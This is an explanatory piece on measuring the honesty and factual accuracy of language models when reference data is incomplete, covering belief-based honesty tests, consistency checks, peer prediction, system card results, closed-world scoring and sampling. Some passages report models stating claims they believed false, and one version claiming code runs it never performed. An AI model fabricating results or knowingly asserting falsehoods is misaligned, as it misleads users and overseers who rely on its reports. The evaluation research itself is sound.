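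The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe needs better information, but if a model knows the drug is dangerous and calls it safe anyway, more medical knowledge may only make its lies more convincing.

MASK covers known facts, so evaluators could detect most of the lies by checking what models say under pressure against those facts. Comparing statements with beliefs adds more when evaluators don't know the truth themselves, for example when a model reports on work that they can't repeat. But in those cases they also have the least evidence about whether they have identified the belief correctly.

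### Consistency checks

Another approach is to compare a model's answers with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this to predictions, whose truth nobody can check yet. A program generates yes-or-no questions from news articles, then prompts a model for the probabilities of logically related events.

The paper measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from a model's predictions. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first candidate wins, and another 60 cents for the same bet on the second. A trader who sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the model loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. At least one of the two probabilities must be wrong, and the evaluators can tell this before the election.

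The paper also found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate once the answers were known. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite passes this kind of test without using any information about the events. In a two-candidate race, a model that gives 90% to the eventual loser and 10% to the winner is also perfectly consistent.

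The question-writing instructions require each question to have a definite answer by a stated date, so researchers can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. Many unverified claims, such as one about what Marie Curie ate before her first lecture, have no such date. For these, a consistency check can expose a contradiction but can't confirm an answer.

### Peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer using the answers of other models. In its method, called peer prediction, one model (the source) answers a question, and another (the expert) tries to predict the answer of a third (the target). The source's score depends on how much its answer helps the expert predict the target's.

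For example, suppose the expert gives the target's actual answer a probability of 40% before seeing the source's answer and 60% afterwards. With a logarithmic score, the source earns ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the source's answer had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 20%, the source would have earned ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. The method relies on separate models having learned about the same world, so that a true answer from one tends to help predict the others' answers.

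*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* presents this as a way for weak evaluators to compare strong models, and reports that it resists deception. That resistance is useful because a strong model may fool a weaker one that judges its answers directly. But the scores are relative, so they can rank models but don't show what share of a model's claims are true.

Shared errors are a serious problem. If most models have learned the same misconception, repeating it helps the expert predict their answers, while correcting it may not. This could happen often, since many models learn from much of the same text.

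A true answer that only one model can give may also go unrewarded, because the other models' knowledge serves as the reference and it has gaps too. If all the other models are guessing where Strickland was born, the expert earns about zero whether it gives the correct answer, "Guelph", or a wrong one, "Winnipeg".

### Honesty in the system cards of 2026

Developers report their own honesty tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, covers both truth-based and belief-based tests under the heading "Honesty and hallucinations". (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.)

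On factual questions, Anthropic reports the same kind of net score as AA-Omniscience, correct answers minus incorrect ones. This scoring has no separate grade for answers that can't be judged from the answer key, so the score depends on the key being complete.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, slightly below Mythos 5's score but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers, a change that barely shows in the net score.

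In another test in the June card, the model is asked about each false premise twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once indirectly ("How is X usually applied?"). Anthropic reasons that a model is being dishonest if it rejects a premise when asked directly but accepts it when a user takes it for granted. But the "honesty rate" is the share of premises that the model rejects both times. A model that sincerely believes X exists accepts the premise both times and also fails, so the rate partly measures knowledge.

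Scores on MASK have risen since 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% in the original study. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's recent cards use only the public examples, while Ren and colleagues also used 500 that Scale AI keeps private.

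The improvement has not been steady. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to system prompts that steered the model toward false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model recognized that the claims were false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm". Scoring only the truth of its answers could not have shown whether the model was being dishonest or didn't know the claims were false.

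Anthropic calculates the honesty rate as the share of 904 prompts on which the model did not contradict its own belief. Evasive replies count as honest, as they do in the original benchmark, so a model with a rate of 95% may have stated what it believed on fewer than 95% of the prompts.

Some of the tests avoid the problem of an incomplete reference. The evaluators control everything the model could be describing, so they can safely treat anything missing from the record as false. In the June card, one set of prompts asks the model to use tools it doesn't have, such as a program for running code. If it reports a result, the evaluators know that the result is invented. Mythos 5 avoided inventing results on 87% of the prompts, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.8.

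OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates errors from deception more clearly. Its chapter on hallucinations examines conversations that users had flagged. Its alignment section covers tests of whether the model deceives users, including about coding work and a broken search tool.

Evaluators may also be able to learn about a model's beliefs without asking it. For the September card, Anthropic used a program that translates a model's internal activity into plain language. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 that could not run code told a user that one strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in its runs. The translation of its internal activity at that point described an invented account of an experiment. The evaluators could check this translation because the conversation showed that the model had run nothing. For a claim that nobody can verify, they would have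 to trust the translation.

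## When may an unconfirmed claim be counted as false, and what should be reported when it may not?

An evaluator may fairly count an unconfirmed claim as false when the reference would almost certainly contain it if it were true. Some references meet this condition for some kinds of claim. When the condition isn't met, the evaluator can report a range of possible scores and narrow it by checking a sample of the unconfirmed claims by hand.

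### The case for closed-world scoring

Many references are nearly complete for particular questions, as a timetable is for scheduled trains. An evaluator who marks a claim "unknown" when it is missing from such a reference ignores good evidence that it is false.

Evaluators also need definite grades, because a training reward has to be a number and a leaderboard has to rank models. Dropping unverified claims gives a definite grade too, but it lets a model invent details without penalty as long as no source contradicts them.

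Another argument is that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim. A judge can reject a citation when the lawyer can't produce the case, without proving that the case is fictitious. Readers of a chatbot's answer may reasonably want the same standard, since a claim they can't check may be of little use to them even if it is true. This is a good reason to penalize unsupported claims, as long as the evaluator presents the score as a measure of support, not of truth.

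### The local closed-world assumption

The local closed-world assumption applies the closed-world rule only where a reference already has some information. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Vault*, used it to build a knowledge graph from web pages. They had extracted about 1.6 billion candidate triples and needed examples labelled true or false to train the programs that estimated how likely each triple was. Freebase could supply the true ones. But it had no nationality for 75% of people, so they thought it "rather dangerous" to call everything missing from Freebase false. Instead, they looked up which objects Freebase listed for the triple's subject and relation:

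- If the list included the triple's object, they labelled the triple true.
- If the list had other objects but not that one, they labelled it false.
- If the list was empty, they discarded the triple.

For example, if Freebase gave Donna Strickland's birthplace as Guelph, the rule would count "Winnipeg" as false. If Freebase gave no birthplace, the rule would discard both "Guelph" and "Winnipeg".

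Dong and colleagues used the same rule to label their test data. They report that about 90% of the triples with an estimated probability of 90% were true. But they left out every triple for which Freebase had an empty list, so this result doesn't show how reliable the estimates were where Freebase had the largest gaps.

This idea is also called the partial completeness assumption. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) used it to find general rules in knowledge graphs, such as that the husband of a child's mother is usually the child's father. Judging a rule requires counterexamples, which a graph of positive facts doesn't contain. Suppose this rule predicts the fathers of 100 children and the graph confirms 40 of the predictions. For another 10 children the graph lists a different father, and for the remaining 50 it lists none. If every unconfirmed prediction counts as wrong,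 the rule is right 40% of the time. Under the partial completeness assumption, only the 10 conflicting predictions count as wrong and the children with no listed father are left out, so the rule is right in 40 of 50 cases, or 80%.

The assumption is valid for relations with a single value, such as birthplace, but Nickel and colleagues point out that it fails for relations such as "starred in". If a graph lists only one of an actor's films, then under the assumption, claims that the actor starred in any of the others count as false.

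Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption worked very well for birthplace, nationality and gender in tests on the knowledge graphs YAGO and Wikidata. Most people have only one nationality, but the assumption can fail for those who have more. It would reject Marie Curie's French citizenship, for example, if the graph listed only her Polish one. An evaluator that compares names literally could also reject a correct but less precise birthplace, such as "Ontario" when the graph lists "Guelph".

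### Invented software packages

Software package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, are among the best references for closed-world scoring. If a model tells a user to install a package from PyPI and PyPI has no package of that name, the claim that it is available there can be counted as false. The mistake can be dangerous, because an attacker can register the invented name and upload malware under it.

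Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 responses to programming questions from five models and looked up the packages they named. Churilov searched each registry with two lookup methods and counted a name as absent only if both failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed or a server returned an error, Churilov labeled the name "unknown". Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model.

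Earlier versions of the study relied on saved lists of package names from 2025, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of supposedly invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them. Another 189 had been counted as invented because the evaluator looked up the wrong name. Python code can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it (PyYAML, for instance, is imported as "yaml"), so an evaluator who searches for the import name can count correct code as an error even if the registry is complete.

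Whether a name counts as invented can also depend on when it is checked. The models invented 2,282 package names, and 25 of these had been registered about six months later. Churilov still counted the 25 as invented because the packages did not exist when the models named them.

### Invented court cases and articles

Registries of court cases are less complete. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight ChatGPT models write legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. GPT-5.1 cited a nonexistent case or gave a case the wrong name in 6.57% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o.

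In a separate test, they asked models to find false citations in legal briefs. The briefs contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, apparently treating their absence as proof. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, confirmed 40 of the others through further searches, and left 33 unresolved.

Canada has a free database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of cases decided after 2001. A recent Canadian case that is missing from CanLII is therefore much more suspicious than a US case that is missing from CourtListener. However, CanLII doesn't allow automated access by AI agents, as Liu and colleagues note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

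When a model rarely invents citations, most of those missing from a registry may be real, even if the registry is nearly complete. Suppose a registry lacks 5% of real cases, and a model invents 60 of its 1,000 citations. The registry will also lack 47 of the 940 real ones, so 56% of the missing citations are invented. If a better model invents only 10 of its 1,000 citations, the registry will lack about 50 of the 990 real ones, and only 17% of the missing citations are invented. A missing citation from the first model is therefore reasonable to suspect, but counting the second model's missing citations as false would usually be a mistake.

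No single registry covers all academic articles, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references had failed to match even before language models became popular, because of formatting errors or sources that the databases didn't cover. The researchers therefore attributed only the increase over this earlier failure rate to invented references. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts papers in the social sciences and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

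This method estimates how many references are invented but not which ones, so it can't grade an individual answer. It also depends on the ordinary failure rate staying the same over time.

Finding a reference in a database doesn't prove that the article exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper that was never published. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 13 automatic checkers and found that they wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of valid references.

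### Finding out which parts of a reference are complete

The people who maintain a reference can record where it is complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe two kinds of statement for this. With a completeness statement, maintainers declare that the reference contains every fact of a certain type, such as all the students Marie Curie advised. If that list is complete and doesn't include Louis de Broglie, she did not advise him. The other kind gives the number of facts that exist. In one of their examples, Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge graph lists two, about 5%, so the absence of an award is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it. If the graph listed all 37, an evaluator could safely reject any other.

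Such statements already exist in some sources. Some cast lists on the film website IMDb are marked as complete, and Wikipedia articles sometimes give the number of students a researcher supervised. Programs can also look for indirect signs, such as a list that has stopped growing or a subject with a long Wikipedia page. By combining such signs, researchers could predict well whether a list was complete for nine of the ten relations they tested, all except spouses.

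Editors can also record negative facts, for example that Stephen Hawking did not win a Nobel Prize. A claim that he won one is then refuted instead of unverified. Editors can't record every negative fact, so this works best for false claims that people are likely to make.

Without information about completeness, programs can draw false conclusions from gaps in the data. *Completeness-aware Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs* (Pellissier Tanon, Stepanova and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of concluding that all artists have won an award. This could happen under the partial completeness assumption, because an artist with no recorded awards never counts as a counterexample.

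In *Start from Zero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested programs that predict a whole set of missing triples, and tried to infer negative facts from the graph itself. They counted a prediction outside the answer key as false only if the graph already linked the same two entities by a sufficiently different relation, and as unknown otherwise. For instance, if the graph lists Ann as Ben's mother, the prediction that Ann is Ben's employer counts as false. Relations such as "father" and "parent" are too similar for one to rule out the other. They treated two relations as similar if at least 80% of the pairs linked by one were also linked by the other.

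This partial-open-world rule is convenient because it needs no human labels, but it can mark a true claim as false, since mothers sometimes employ their sons. It is therefore a weaker basis for calling a claim false than a conflict with a recorded birthplace.

### Reporting a range

When an evaluator can't tell whether the reference is complete, a single score may be misleading. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, and a checker gives the verdicts in the first three rows of this table.

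| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 60 |
| Refuted | 5 | 1 |
| Unverified | 25 | 39 |
| Precision with unverified claims counted as false | 70% | 60% |
| Precision with unverified claims dropped | 93% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest possible share of true claims | 70% to 95% | 60% to 99% |

Model A leads if unverified claims count as false, and model B leads if they are dropped. Zhang and colleagues' precision score averages each model's results under these two rules, which gives 82% for A and 79% for B. But a model's true precision may not be halfway between its two results.

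The last row requires no assumption about the unverified claims. The lowest figure applies if they are all false and the highest if they are all true, provided the checker's other verdicts are right. For gpt-5-mini's LLMpedia articles, these limits are 68% and 99%.

If two models' ranges don't overlap, the model with the higher range is more accurate. Here the ranges overlap, so either model could be more accurate. If the same share of each model's unverified claims is true, A is more accurate whenever that share is below 71%. But the share may well differ between models, and the only way to find out is to investigate some of those claims.

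### Checking a random sample

The evaluator can draw a random sample of each model's unverified claims and have people research them, using any source they can find. Suppose 20% of A's sampled claims and 80% of B's prove to be true. The estimated shares of true claims are then

A: 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75%,

B: 60 + 0.8 × 39 = 91%.

Model B is well ahead of Model A, although closed-world scoring put it 10 points behind. Dropping the unverified claims ranked the models correctly but overstated A's accuracy by 18 points.

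A sample of 50 claims per model is enough to show this. Suppose that the table's figures are percentages of many thousands of claims, so that each sample comes from a large pool. If a share q of n sampled claims is true, the standard error of that share is

√(q(1 − q)/n).

This is about 0.057 for both models. Multiplying it by each model's percentage of unverified claims gives a standard error of 1.4 points for A and 2.2 for B. The 95% margins of error are about twice as large, so the estimates are 75 ± 3 for A and 91 ± 4 for B. The difference between them is 16 ± 5 points.

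These margins account only for sampling error. They don't account for mistakes in labeling claims as supported or refuted, so the researchers should check some of those claims as well. The researchers also shouldn't know which model made each claim.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) automatically compared 17,443 article references from four models with two databases. They were unable to resolve 36% to 61% of the references, depending on the model and prompt. They checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained unresolved.

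They then applied these proportions to all the results. With an ordinary prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references were real, 15.7% were invented and 46.2% were unresolved. After the adjustment, about 43% were real, 37% invented and 20% unresolved. Under the original results, the share of real references could be anywhere from 38% to 84%. The adjustment narrows this range to between 43% and 63%, before allowing for sampling error.

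However, they used the same proportions for every model. If one model's unresolved references are real much more often than another's, as in the example of A and B, this adjustment will not account for the difference. To compare models, evaluators need a separate sample for each.

### A similar problem in document search

Researchers who test search engines have long faced a similar problem. Their test collections contain far more documents than people can read, so assessors usually judge only those that the participating systems rank near the top. For years, researchers counted the rest as irrelevant, which penalized new systems for finding relevant documents that earlier ones had missed.

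In 2004, Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees proposed a score called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. It depends only on how often a system ranks documents judged irrelevant above those judged relevant. If R is the number of documents judged relevant, then

bpref = (1/R) × the sum of (1 − n/R) over those R documents,

where n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above the relevant one, up to a maximum of R.

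Suppose R is 2 and a system's first five results are unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, unjudged and relevant. The first relevant document has no judged irrelevant document above it and contributes 1. The second has one above it and contributes 0.5, so bpref, the average of the two, is 0.75. Average precision, a standard score, takes the share of results that are relevant up to and including each relevant document, then averages these shares. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, the shares are 1/2 and 2/5, and average precision is 0.45.

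Buckley and Voorhees found that bpref ranked systems much as the standard scores did when the judgments were nearly complete, and that its rankings changed less than theirs when judgments were removed. Like the less top-heavy ranking scores for knowledge graphs, bpref reduces the effect of missing judgments but can't supply them.

The method suits document search better than it suits factual claims. Assessors usually leave a document unjudged only because of its rank, and they could decide whether it is relevant by reading it. Factual claims often go unverified because they are false, so ignoring the unverified ones can hide many errors.

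### Cost and claims that nobody can settle

Human checks are slow. If each claim takes 10 minutes, 50 checks for each of two models take about 17 hours, and 50 checks for each of 50 models take more than 400 hours. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many checks. This much checking is practical for a major benchmark but not for every small experiment.

Evaluators can save time by checking claims only from models whose ranges overlap, and by reusing verdicts when several models make the same claim. A better automatic search leaves fewer claims unverified, which reduces the margin of error for a given number of checks. Human checks are too slow to grade every answer during training, so developers can train models on questions for which the reference is known to be complete, and use human checks to evaluate the finished model.

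Experts will fail to settle some claims. Zhao, Tang and Qian couldn't settle 15 of their 35 references. The evaluator can still report a smaller range by counting the unsettled claims first as all false, then as all true. Suppose that of 50 unverified claims from model B, experts find 30 true and 8 false, and can't settle the other 12. Between 60% and 84% of the sample is true, so B's overall accuracy is between 83% and 93%. If they find 10 of A's claims true and 35 false, and can't settle 5, A's overall accuracy is between 75% and 78%. B is more accurate even if all 12 of its unsettled claims are false and all 5 of A's are true.

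If the ranges still overlap after the check, the evaluator should report that the order is unknown. Some claims will stay unsettled however much time experts spend on them, such as what Marie Curie ate before her first lecture. An evaluator can reasonably penalize a model for stating such a claim as fact, since the model almost certainly lacked good evidence for it. But that penalty belongs in a separate score for unjustified claims, because the claim may be true.
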